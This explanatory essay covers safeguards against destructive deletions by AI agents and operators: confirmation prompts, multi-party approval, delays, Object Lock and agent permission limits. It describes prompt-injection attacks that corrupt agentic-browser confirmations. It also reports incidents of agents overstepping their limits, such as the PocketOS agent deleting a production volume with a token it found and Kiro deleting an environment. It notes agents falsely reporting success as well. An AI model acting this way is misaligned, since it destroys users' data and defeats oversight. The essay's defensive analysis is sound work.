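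Whether the phone names the right operation can depend on what writes the message. If the language model writes it, the phone might show "Remove unused staging storage" for a request to delete prod-db. The model could do this by mistake, or because it picked up the sentence from a web page that an attacker wrote. The provider can check which client sent the message and, if the client signs the request, that nobody changed it on the way, but neither check compares the message with the operation.

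Fixed code in the client is better, because it can copy the arguments of the tool call word for word, as Auth0's function does in part. The text then matches the call, but it may still be useless to the person reading it. The call might contain only a volume identifier, and the client may have no information that deleting the volume also deletes 14 backups.

The service that will carry out the deletion is best placed to write the approval message. It has to look up the volume in its own records anyway, and those records include the name, the environment and the number of backups. The service can do this within CIBA by acting as the client itself. The agent calls the service, which pauses the deletion and asks the provider for the user's consent. The token then goes to the service without passing through the agent. This is closer to the uses Fernandez and colleagues had in mind. In their examples,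 a bank teller authenticates a customer and a shopper approves a payment at a till, so the party that wants the evidence requests it.

Naming the operation helps only if the screen shows it accurately. In 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transfer that their screens misdescribed.

### The Verifiable Action Card

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a confirmation that uses none of the agent's words. It is for agentic browsers, in which a language model clicks, types and submits forms on the user's behalf. A page the agent reads can contain hidden instructions, which an attacker can also use to corrupt the confirmation. In this attack, which security researchers call Lies-in-the-Loop, the attacker pads the confirmation prompt with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view, or induces the agent to write a misleading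 summary.

In one of the test cases, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labeled "Save draft", but the form behind it contains hidden fields that order a transfer of 5,000 to the attacker. An ordinary confirmation takes its wording from the button, so the user approves "Save draft" and the transfer goes through.

Irshad and colleagues put the difference in two lines:

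ordinary confirmation: σ = f(ℓ, m)

Verifiable Action Card: σ = g(θ(a), I)

An attacker who controls a web page can shape both its label and the text the model writes, so a description based on either can make a harmful action look harmless. The approval card therefore takes its description from the action's true parameters and the instruction the user typed.

To build the card, ordinary code in the browser, with no language model involved, inspects the button the agent is about to press and the form around it. It reads the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file to be uploaded. It uses the form's structure, not the button's label, to decide whether the action will send or change something. It then compares these details with the user's instruction. The code marks the action as elevated risk if the recipient is an outside party the user never named, if the amount is one she never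 mentioned, or if she only asked the agent to read something. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page cannot draw, and Deny is the most prominent button. If the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction, a lighter prompt with a single tap is enough.

A page could show a legitimate payee while the user reads the card, then swap in another when she taps Approve. To bind the approval to the payment, the browser also rereads the recipient and amount as the request leaves. If either differs from what she approved, it stops the request and shows the card again.

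The researchers tested an agent on 24 web pages hosted on their own machine, 13 with attacks and 11 with ordinary tasks. They used five language models and four kinds of confirmation, for 293 trials in total. They judged each trial by what the web server had received, so an agent's false report of success could not distort the count.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Confirmations per ordinary task |
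|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Worded from the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary confirmation hardly helped, since 72% of attacks succeeded with it and 78% without. The card stopped every attack on every model, including the payee swap, and blocked no ordinary task. It worked as well without the markings that identify page text for the model, so the protection came from inspecting the form. In a separate run of 40 trials with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the attack success rate also fell from 80% to zero.

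These results are weaker evidence about human approval than they seem, because fixed rules played the user. With the ordinary confirmation, the rule approved unless the text contained an alarming word, such as "delete", "transfer" or "pay", that was absent from the user's task. With the card, it approved unless the card carried the elevated-risk mark. The payee swap got past the risk rules because the card showed the payee the user had named, and only the second reading of the request stopped it. A browser that automatically blocked every marked action and every swap would have scored the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the risk rules and the second reading together stopped every attack in the test without blocking an ordinary task, but it gives no evidence that a person would read the card.

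Irshad and colleagues say the simulated user differs between the two conditions only in what he is shown, but the rules above also differ. If he had followed the rule for ordinary confirmations literally, he would have approved the disguised transfer even after seeing the card's true description, because his own task contained the word "transfer".

The paper acknowledges several limits. A distracted user would do worse with any of these confirmations, and only a study with real people can measure how much worse. The comparison with the user's instruction relies on matching text, so it can miss a recipient whom the user described in other words. The results come from one agent and a limited set of attacks. The card can't help a user who has been talked into ordering the harmful action herself. Some of the reporting is also careless. One passage refers to ten scenarios, while the rest of the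 paper has 24, and the lowest attack success rate without protection is 68% in one place and 80% in another. Two of the five models account for 248 of the 293 trials.

The card also appears on the computer where the agent runs. Irshad and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch the browser's frame or the operating system, which is reasonable for an agent that can act only on web pages. But a coding agent that can run any command on the laptop might alter the browser or press Approve itself. The card would then no longer be out-of-band, although the researchers use the term, so a phone is a better place to show it.

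The method of building the card is easier to apply to deletions than the screen is. Irshad and colleagues suggest describing API calls by their address, path and method. They also discuss concurrent work by Weng, which applies the same principle to coding agents by decoding the actual command before asking for approval. By their account, Weng's design prompts the user too often and has not been tried with live agents. For a cloud volume, the service could do the same by looking up the identifier in its own records, without having to guess a command's effect from the outside.

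### When nobody answers

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* begins by warning that reviewers start to approve without looking if every action of an agent goes to a human, and that nothing limits the agent if no action does. AWS therefore sorts operations by risk. The agent may read data on its own, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need stricter review, which can mean several reviewers or an out-of-band approval.

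Fixed rules should classify requests by risk. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, since that content could cause the model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. The Verifiable Action Card follows the same principle.

The two disagree about what the reviewer should see. AWS says reviewers need the agent's chain of reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences as well as the proposed action. Irshad and colleagues would keep text from the model out of the evidence. In the PocketOS case, the agent's reasoning would presumably have included its guess that the volume belonged to staging, which might have reassured a busy reviewer. Reasoning does help a reviewer judge why an agent proposed an action, so a sensible screen would put the service's own description of the operation first and present the reasoning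 separately, as the agent's claim.

AWS also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later operations that match it run without further approval. It says each one should be limited to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and be open to inspection and withdrawal. High-risk operations should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS says nobody should issue an approval for all future operations of a type. The token that the PocketOS agent found was effectively an approval of that kind.

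One of Amazon's patterns handles the wait with Step Functions, its tool for running multi-step processes. The process creates a token and pauses. An approval app receives the token, shows the reviewer the decision to be made, and reports the outcome to Step Functions, without the reviewer handling the token. A simpler pattern, for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, pauses the agent before a function runs. The application receives the function's name and the values it would run with, and the user accepts or refuses. Those values are better evidence than a summary, although the application still controls how they are shown.

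AWS considers an approval process without a time limit a mistake because it can stall the agent's work indefinitely. When the limit passes, the process can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management, or fall back to a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the operation. An expired CIBA request also blocks the operation. Blocking is nearly always the right default for a deletion, since keeping a volume until morning adds little to the storage bill. But a disk that fills up at night can stop a live system until somebody clears it, and a company that expects such cases needs a second person on call.

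A time limit in the agent's own workflow blocks only deletions that go through that workflow. If an approval request expires unanswered and the agent finds a token like the one in the PocketOS case, it can send the deletion straight to the API without a phone prompt. The service itself has to require approval for every deletion, whichever credential is used.

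## The case for a second person

A service that requires approval for every deletion still depends on the person who approves. That person may be rushed, misinformed about what the disk contains, or trying to destroy the data. A device code or phone approval doesn't stop a malicious employee who holds the device. The proposed remedy is to require another person's consent before anyone can destroy the last copy of any data.

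A second person also helps when everyone is honest. The Uber contractor faced the stream of login requests alone, and one acceptance let the attacker in. If a colleague had also had to agree, the attacker would have had to wear down two people, and the colleague might have asked why the contractor was logging in so often. A developer who has worked with a coding agent all afternoon has absorbed the agent's account of the task, so if the agent has mistaken production for staging, the developer may well have done the same. A colleague who first hears of the volume when the request arrives is more likely to ask what is on it.

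### Splitting the password and the device

The simplest way to require a second person needs no special product. A company that uses MFA delete can give the root password to one employee and the code device to another. To erase old versions, the first logs in, calls the second, and explains what he wants to delete, and she reads him the six-digit code. A company can get much the same effect by having the service text its codes to a colleague's phone.

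Most of the protection comes from the phone call. The code doesn't specify what will be deleted, so the colleague has only the caller's description to go on, but she can ask which bucket he means and why the deletion has to happen today. If they get used to exchanging codes over chat, an agent working in his account could ask for one in his name. A company that relies on split custody should therefore require people to ask for codes by voice.

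The split is also easy to get wrong during setup. If the password holder registers an authenticator app, he can keep a copy of its secret and generate every later code himself. A hardware token prevents this. The company must also keep him from having sole control of the account's email address and phone number, because anyone who controls both can reset the device.

Even a well-arranged split depends on both employees being available. If either is ill, nobody can delete anything, and if one resigns without handing over, nobody can until the company goes through account recovery. Multi-party approval systems deal with this by naming more approvers than they need.

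### AWS Multi-party approval, from request to result

Amazon's system divides the work among three roles. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* calls the operator the requester. An administrator chooses a team of N approvers, who vote on requests, and sets the number M who must agree. AWS advises that nobody should fill more than one role. It asks for between three and 20 approvers and at least two approvals, and the team becomes active only when everyone invited has accepted.

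AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* uses the example of a team of five approvers, three of whom must agree. When an operator requests a protected operation, AWS first checks that he has permission to run it, since the team's approval is an additional requirement. AWS then holds the operation, opens a 24-hour session, and emails all five approvers. Each can open a web portal that shows the operation, who requested it and when, the account and region it came from, and any comment the operator added. The third approval starts the operation immediately, using the operator's permissions if he still has them. If fewer than three approvals arrive within 24 hours, AWS rejects the request. AWS doesn't email the approvers the result, so they must return to the portal to learn whether the operation has run.

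An approver must also enter a six-digit code that AWS emails to her when she votes. The code is valid for ten minutes and allows three attempts. AWS (2026) introduced it in February because a company's identity administrator, who can reset other people's credentials, could otherwise log in as each approver in turn and satisfy a three-person rule alone. AWS (2026) extended the code to votes on backup vaults in May. The fix works as long as the administrator cannot also read the approvers' email, but in a small company he quite possibly can.

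The best part of the design is that once a team is active, the administrator can only request a new threshold, new members or the team's removal, and the team has to approve. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes the same principle for backup vaults, where detaching the team from a vault requires the team's consent. MFA delete, by comparison, lets a root user with one valid code switch the protection off. AWS also recommends keeping the team in a separate organisation set up for recovery, where an intruder who has taken over the main one can't easily edit it.

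However, AWS's teams do not vote on deletions. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations that can require a team's approval. For backups, these are granting or revoking a recovery account's access to a vault and attaching or detaching the team. The other service on the list handles payment cryptography, where the team approves the import of root certificates. The team mainly exists to let trusted people reach the backups when an attacker controls the company's primary account. The mechanism would let Amazon add "delete volume" to the list, but a company that wants two people to agree before a volume is deleted has to build that check itself.

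### A system that counts the requester

North Pole Security, which sells a management tool called Workshop, counts approvals differently. The person who makes a request is automatically its first approver and cannot vote on it again, so a threshold of two means the requester and one other administrator. A company cannot switch the system on unless it has at least as many administrators as the threshold. By default, requests expire after 24 hours and the system rejects them.

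Counting the requester toward the approval threshold is reasonable when the requester is human. But if an agent sends the request from an administrator's session, a threshold of two might be met by the agent and one person, who could be hurried or deceived. A company that lets agents act for its administrators would need a threshold of three to be sure of two human decisions.

North Pole Security also has an optional setting that lets requests made with an API key run immediately, without approval, so that automated jobs don't wait for people. With the setting on, a person still needs approval to create or alter a key, and a key can never approve or reject a request. The second limit is valuable because an agent that has only a key cannot give the missing approval. But with the setting on, the agent doesn't need approval, so a two-person rule configured this way would have let the PocketOS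 agent's request through.

Other vendors are adding the same kind of control. Snowflake, which hosts company data for analysis, made its version generally available on 4 August 2026. Kawabata (2026) tested it on a network policy change, including cases where the approver rejected the request or the requester cancelled it.

### What a second approver is worth

Let p be the chance that an approver accepts a bad request. If two approvers err independently, the chance that both accept it is

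p × p = p²

If each approver misses a bad request with probability p = 0.1, one approver lets through one bad request in ten, two let through one in a hundred, and three let through one in a thousand. This reduction makes multi-party rules attractive, but the figures hold only if the approvers' errors are independent.

Now suppose that a share c of the failures has a cause that affects both approvers, such as a misleading description that both of them read. In those cases the second approver fails whenever the first does, so the chance of a double failure is p. In the remaining share, 1 − c, it is still p². Together that makes

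cp + (1 − c)p²

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the result is 0.05 + 0.005, or 0.055. The second approver therefore cuts failures by 45%, compared with 90% under the assumption of independence.

| Approvals required | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0505 |

The right-hand column never falls below 0.05, however many approvers the company adds. Reducing c can lower the figure further. If two approvers share only a quarter of their failures, it drops to 0.0325, which is lower than the figure for a hundred approvers at c = 0.5. These values of p and c are illustrations, and real ones would vary with the people, the screen and the request. A company can still use the formula to assess a proposed approver by asking what could fool her that would not also fool the others.

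In AWS's portal, for example, all five approvers can read the operator's comment. If an agent wrongly writes "removing unused staging storage" there, all five can see the same false description.

### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from the company's offline reserves, but their approval handed the reserves to thieves. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then, and attributes the theft to the North Korean group Lazarus.

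Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that moves funds only after enough of its named owners have signed. The wallet, provided by Safe, required three of six signatures, according to Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*. A signer reads the proposed transfer on Safe's web page, then approves it on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key and has its own screen. On paper, this is an excellent out-of-band system, because three people must consent, each on a separate device that an attacker on the internet cannot operate.

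The thieves changed Safe's web page without attacking the cryptography. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, they infected a Safe developer's laptop and got past multi-factor login by using AWS tokens that were already active, which is the weakness of entering a code once per session. They then altered the page's script so that it behaved normally until one of Bybit's signers was about to sign. Rivas and colleagues found that the script then saved a copy of the real transfer, sent a different operation to the signer's device, and put the original details back once the device had signed.

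The substituted operation gave the thieves control of the wallet. Safe's wallets can run another program through an ordinary call (type 0) or a delegate call (type 1). A delegate call runs the other program's code as if it belonged to the wallet, so that code can rewrite the wallet's records. The thieves changed the type from 0 to 1 and pointed the wallet at a program they had prepared. Its one useful function was named "transfer" but instead overwrote the record that tells the wallet which code to run. The replacement code let the thieves empty the wallet.

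Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in a statement carried by Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* that all the signers saw the same disguised web page, which showed the intended transfer with the correct address and URL. Zhou was the last to sign. According to CertiK, a blockchain security company, he explained in a livestream two hours after the theft that the page looked right, that the data changed on its way to his Ledger hardware wallet, and that he hadn't verified it there. Cyfrin quotes him as saying he "didn't check fully".

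It is less certain what the devices showed, and Rivas and colleagues had to reconstruct it. Some hardware wallets support a standard called EIP-712 and can display the fields of such a message one by one. On these, a signer would have seen an unfamiliar destination address, a long string of hexadecimal characters, and a 1 where there was normally a 0. Other devices would have asked for a blind signature, in which the signer approves data the device can't display in readable form. Even the 1 might not have alarmed an expert, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegate call from the same wallet on 14 January. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) also says that people could easily mistake the altered request for the original, even with the two side by side.

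So the signers probably had a trusted display showing accurate information that hardly anyone could have interpreted. They relied on the page they could read, which the thieves controlled. In the formula, c was close to 1, because one altered script misled every signer whose approval the wallet needed. A fourth or fifth signer looking at the same page would probably have done no better.

According to CertiK, attackers used the same trick before Bybit, stealing about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024. They compromised several developers' devices, which then showed one transaction while sending another to the hardware wallet.

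Investigators agree more about the cause than early reports suggest. The security firm Sygnia, whose report DL News saw, traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's. A second firm, Verichains, agreed, and Safe confirmed the findings. Cyfrin's lesson gives a different explanation, that malware on a signer's computer probably falsified the page. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), a study of three large thefts, faults Bybit's procedures for too little independent verification of a transaction before people approved it and for not monitoring the signing process for anomalies.

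Several of the proposed repairs would lower c by giving at least one check a different source of information:

- CertiK recommends verifying the data on a separate device. Trail of Bits reckons that doing this rigorously takes several minutes per transaction, which is unrealistic for ordinary users but seems cheap for moving a billion dollars or deleting a production database.
- Trail of Bits promotes EIP-7730, a standard under which the makers of a blockchain program publish a file that tells hardware wallets how to describe its operations in plain words, such as "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC".
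- Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed policies. A rule against unexpected delegate calls would have caught this one.
- *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signing systems each decode the exact bytes and check their effects, with no web page in between, and that operations which replace a wallet's code go through a separate procedure.

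Safe has since made its servers reject a proposal whose signature doesn't match its stated content. This check should have exposed the mismatch at the first signature, because the script restored the original details after the device had signed. Rivas and colleagues caution that the thieves could also have falsified what the page displayed, and then they wouldn't have needed to send the server mismatched data.

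The second approver of a deletion should check a different source from the first. If the first reads the request in the portal, the second can look up the volume's identifier in the cloud provider's console, from her own machine, before she approves.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

A two-person rule protects only the operations it covers, and in late 2025 Amazon's reportedly did not cover the work of its own coding agents. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account. In mid-December, AWS engineers let the company's agent Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second incident,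 involving another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer.

In both incidents, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated the tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the December event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a manual change. It says the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson also told the Financial Times that the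 engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Reuters carried a similar statement that the failure affected a single cost-management service, not AWS generally.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone implies. In both, an agent, or an engineer using one, acted with more permission than intended, and the outage was fairly small. They do conflict over the second incident, although Amazon had earlier said only that it didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which doesn't rule out an effect on an internal one. Amazon's rebuttal does not address the report that the usual second approval was missing, but it does say that Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon would hardly have needed to do that if a second person had already been reviewing every such change.

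It seems to me more useful to look at the missing review than to argue over whether this was an AI failure or a permissions failure. Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer who is running it, so even when it works it adds no second person. An agent that inherits a senior engineer's exemption from review can use that exemption much faster than the engineer did. None of these accounts mentions lost data, so the case is better evidence about missing review than about irreversible deletion.

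Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting the documents were written for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

### Absent approvers

When an operation needs a second person's approval, a legitimate request can fail because that person is unavailable. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of answering within the 24 hours. If a request needs approval from two specific people, both will answer 81% of the time, so nearly one in five legitimate requests will fail. If it needs any three approvals from a team of five, enough people will answer 99% of the time. These figures assume that approvers' absences are unrelated, which isn't true on a public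 holiday.

However, spare approvers make it easier for a bad request to pass. If p = 0.1 again, mistakes are independent, and all five members of a team vote even if some refuse, a bad request gets at least two approvals 8.1% of the time, only slightly below the 10% for a single approver. Requiring three approvals lowers this to about 0.9%. A company could make any one refusal final, but then one stubborn or mistaken member could block everything. AWS ends a session only when enough members approve or enough refuse.

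Approval teams can also stop working as people change jobs, lose interest or stop reading the emails. AWS counts an approver as inactive if she has failed to respond in two or more sessions or her login no longer works. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals, which an administrator can run to find such people before a real request depends on them. Finding them early matters because a team must approve changes to its own membership. This rule protects the team from tampering, but if three members of a three-of-five team have left, the remaining two can't approve their replacements.

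### Emergencies and override accounts

AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must run without delay. It stores every approval team in its Northern Virginia region, and the other regions rely on that region. A company trying to recover during an outage there might be unable to reach its approvers' portal.

The usual solution when approvers are absent is an override, or break-glass, account, which can act without the team. Its password might be kept in a sealed envelope or a safe. Anyone who gets the password can act alone, so an attacker will look for it first. If somebody saves the credentials in a configuration file, an agent can find them the way the PocketOS agent found its token. North Pole Security's exemption for API keys is a permanent override of this kind, though the company presents it as a convenience for automation.

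Companies can make this compromise safer by splitting the override account's password between two people, or by alerting the whole team whenever someone uses it. Better still, they can limit what the account can do. Most emergencies call for restoring data, adding storage or regaining access to a locked account, and none of these requires permission to delete the last copy of any data. AWS takes a similar approach to recovery. The recovery account can restore the backups through an access point whose contents nobody can change or delete, and the team must vote to approve that access.

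## The case for delay, undo and withheld permission

An account without permission to delete the last copy of any data needs nobody's consent in an emergency, because nothing it does is final. Some would design every system this way, arguing that confirmations come too early. A service asks for consent before the deletion, when everything still works and the approver has only a description to go on. An hour later, customers are complaining and anyone can see that the volume held the live database. Bybit's signers and the Uber contractor both had to decide before the consequences were visible. If the data still exists when they become visible, a wrong decision does little harm.

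Agents make the argument stronger. An agent may issue hundreds of commands a day, and if each one needs consent, either the agent waits or the approver stops reading the requests. An undo window takes nobody's time until something goes wrong. On this view, a service should keep deleted data long enough for people to discover a mistake, or not let the operator destroy it at all, even with confirmation. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

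### Railway's 48-hour delay

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete, but Railway responded with a delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would become final only after 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups.

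Abdelwahab had earlier explained how the delay works for the dashboard in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. Railway records a deletion time 48 hours ahead, emails the workspace's administrators and waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, Railway clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data on the machine that holds it. If the process itself fails, Railway clears the deletion time and reports the error.

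In the code he published, the delay was optional. A request that didn't specify it, or that lacked a user's identity, deleted the volume immediately. The dashboard also required the user to be an administrator and to pass a second-factor check if they had set one up. Railway mentions only the delay in its two accounts of the April fix, so an agent with a valid token can presumably still schedule a deletion on its own.

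An agent can do more lasting damage without deleting the volume. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, told Railway's forum that he had accidentally replaced a production database volume. He was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that he could not recover the data if he had wiped the volume. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that has the database password can also empty the tables, which leaves the volume in place, so the grace period never starts. In *Volume data loss*, a thread from September 2026, a customer reported empty tables, and Railway's support bot replied that the storage was healthy and that there were no automatic snapshots to restore.

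The delay varies between providers. NetApp, which makes storage systems, keeps a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. Akamai's *Delete a volume* says the operation cannot be undone.

### The waiting period for encryption keys

Destroying an encryption key can do more damage than deleting a disk, because every copy of every file encrypted under the key becomes unreadable. Operators must therefore schedule a key's destruction in AWS Key Management Service (KMS) 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 as the default, and anyone with the right permission can cancel it before the wait ends.

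The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so programs that need it start to fail while the mistake is still reversible. The owner can also set an alarm for attempts to use it. Under Railway's system, by contrast, an administrator who misses the email may learn of the deletion only if somebody uses the volume. The KMS warning isn't perfect, because programs working from a secondary key that KMS has already unlocked may carry on for a while. With one type of key, outsiders who hold the public half can also go on encrypting messages, with no warning that nobody will be able to read them.

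The operator chooses how long to wait before a key is deleted. The sample request in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* sets the wait to seven days, the shortest allowed, and an agent that copies the example will request seven days too. A company can enforce a longer minimum with a policy condition described in AWS's *Schedule key deletion*. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion*, identities with full administrator access can already schedule and cancel key deletions, so an agent using an administrator's credentials can do both.

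A company can also import its own key material, the secret data inside the key, and delete that material with no waiting period. AWS calls this deletion temporary because the owner can import the material again, but the owner can do so only if they kept a copy.

### S3 Object Lock

Object Lock sets a retention date on a stored version of a file, and S3 will not erase that version until the date passes. An ordinary deletion still only hides the file, as in any versioned bucket.

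In governance mode, an identity with a special permission can erase a locked version early, or shorten its retention, by adding the header x-amz-bypass-governance-retention to the request. The header is an in-band confirmation because any program can add it, and the AWS console does so automatically, so the protection comes from withholding the permission.

In S3 Object Lock's compliance mode, nobody, including the root user, can delete a locked version early or shorten its retention, even with a one-time code or three approvals. The only way to remove the data early is to close the AWS account. This design reflects the view that some deletions should be impossible, whatever anyone confirms.

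The operator can still make locked data unreadable. If the files are encrypted under a KMS key, someone with permission to delete the key can schedule its deletion, and nobody will be able to read the files after as little as seven days, even if they are locked for seven years. A company that relies on Object Lock has to guard the key at least as well as the bucket.

Compliance mode also makes some mistakes permanent. Suppose an agent uploads 100 terabytes of test output to a bucket that locks every new file for seven years. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the storage costs about $2,000 a month, or $168,000 over seven years, and the company can't delete the files to stop the charge. Locking a file in this mode is therefore also irreversible and deserves some of the caution people usually reserve for deletion.

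### Backups in a separate account

Code Spaces lost its backups because the intruder could reach most of them from the same control panel, and PocketOS's backups were inside the volume that the agent deleted. Railway restored PocketOS from copies that no PocketOS token could access. A company can get the same protection by copying its data to a second account and keeping that account's credentials off any machine where an agent runs.

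The operator in the first account can still stop the copying or damage the data before the next copy. Railway keeps daily volume backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent empties a table and nobody notices for a week, every daily copy will contain the empty table, and the company will have to restore an older weekly copy and lose the changes made since. Wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so for that case Railway recommends a logical dump, a file from which the owner can rebuild the database elsewhere.

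### Denying deletion to the agent

AWS advises companies to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever its task. A developer with permission to delete everything uses her judgement about what to delete, but an agent that runs with her credentials does not have her judgement. A company can give the agent credentials with fewer permissions, or write rules that apply only when an agent is acting.

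Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment. A token for the staging environment should have left PocketOS's production volume out of reach. But these scopes limit where a token works more than what it can do there. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (August 2026), a customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token to give an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and it suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

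AWS offers a finer tool, the session policy, which narrows a role for one session. The agent's effective permissions are

E = R ∩ S

where R is what the role allows and S is what the session policy allows. If the role allows reading, writing and deleting, and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. The service makes this check on every request and doesn't need to ask anyone. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) introduced a similar ceiling in September. It takes effect only when an agent is active, and it never adds a privilege that the user lacks.

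AWS can also treat an agent differently from the person whose credentials it uses. Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a language model. When a request comes through one of AWS's own MCP servers, AWS labels it, and a policy can deny deletions that carry the label. A developer can then delete a file that her agent, using the same credentials through that server, cannot.

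A coding agent can usually run ordinary commands too, which weakens this protection. If it deletes the file from the command line, the request doesn't pass through the MCP server, so it has no label and the denial doesn't apply. AWS acknowledges this and recommends removing the permission from the underlying role or removing the agent's general-purpose tools.

The sample policy has another gap. It denies the agent s3:DeleteObject and s3:DeleteBucket but not s3:DeleteObjectVersion, the separate permission for permanently erasing a stored version. In a versioned bucket, the policy would stop the agent from hiding files, but the agent could still permanently erase them if the developer's role included s3:DeleteObjectVersion.

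Denials can also lapse without anyone noticing. AWS warns that older rules written against its MCP server's own actions "no longer have any effect", and customers have to rewrite them. A company that missed the notice may believe its old rules still block agents.

The sample rule in Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* has a more cautious default. It blocks every tool that isn't marked as read-only, so a new, unmarked tool fails until somebody classifies it. The rule covers only calls to MCP tools, and it can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that manages whole projects.

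### What each mechanism costs

| Mechanism | Who can shorten or lift it | How long an error stays recoverable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's delayed deletion | Nobody, according to its support bot | 48 hours | The old volume takes up space |
| KMS waiting period | Whoever schedules the deletion, down to 7 days or the company's own minimum | 7 to 30 days, sometimes a day more | Programs that need the key fail meanwhile |
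| Object Lock, governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission | Until the retention date | Storage of every locked version |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody, short of closing the account | Until the retention date | Storage that nobody can cancel |
| Backups in a separate account | Administrators of that account | As long as it keeps the copies | Extra storage, and loss of changes since the last copy |
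| Deletion denied to the agent | Whoever manages its permissions | The agent cannot make the error through a route the denial covers | Somebody else must do legitimate deletions |

### Someone has to notice

A delay is more dangerous than an approval request when the approver is on holiday, because a delayed deletion destroys the data if nobody notices it, while an unanswered request leaves the data in place.

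How much this matters depends on how often people use the data. Suppose that somebody is equally likely to notice the loss in any hour, and that on average it takes a time m. The chance that somebody notices within a delay of length T is

1 − e^(−T/m)

If people notice the loss of a live database after 12 hours on average, a 48-hour delay gives a 98% chance that they notice in time to undo the deletion. If they miss an archive only after 30 days on average, the same delay gives about a 6% chance, and a 30-day delay gives 63%. These averages are illustrations, but they show why one delay doesn't suit everything. PocketOS was a favourable case for a 48-hour delay. The agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, rental businesses were in trouble on Saturday morning, and the window would have lasted until Sunday afternoon.

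Administrators can miss the notice. Railway emails them a link that cancels the deletion. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to rescue a volume by attaching it to a service again but couldn't reach the data. Railway's bot explained that the emailed link was the right way to restore it. An agent with access to an administrator's inbox could archive that email while tidying up.

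Delays can also confuse the operator. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) describes attempts to delete an old volume through the API, the command line and the dashboard. The API returned "true", but the volume stayed on the list, so alfer-svg concluded that the deletions had failed when the 48-hour delay had already started. meirelon made the same mistake in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* and kept repeating the command. An agent could easily do the same and then try something more drastic, which would have been risky in alfer-svg's project because it also held a live production volume with a similar name. A service can avoid most of this by replying with the date when the deletion will become final.

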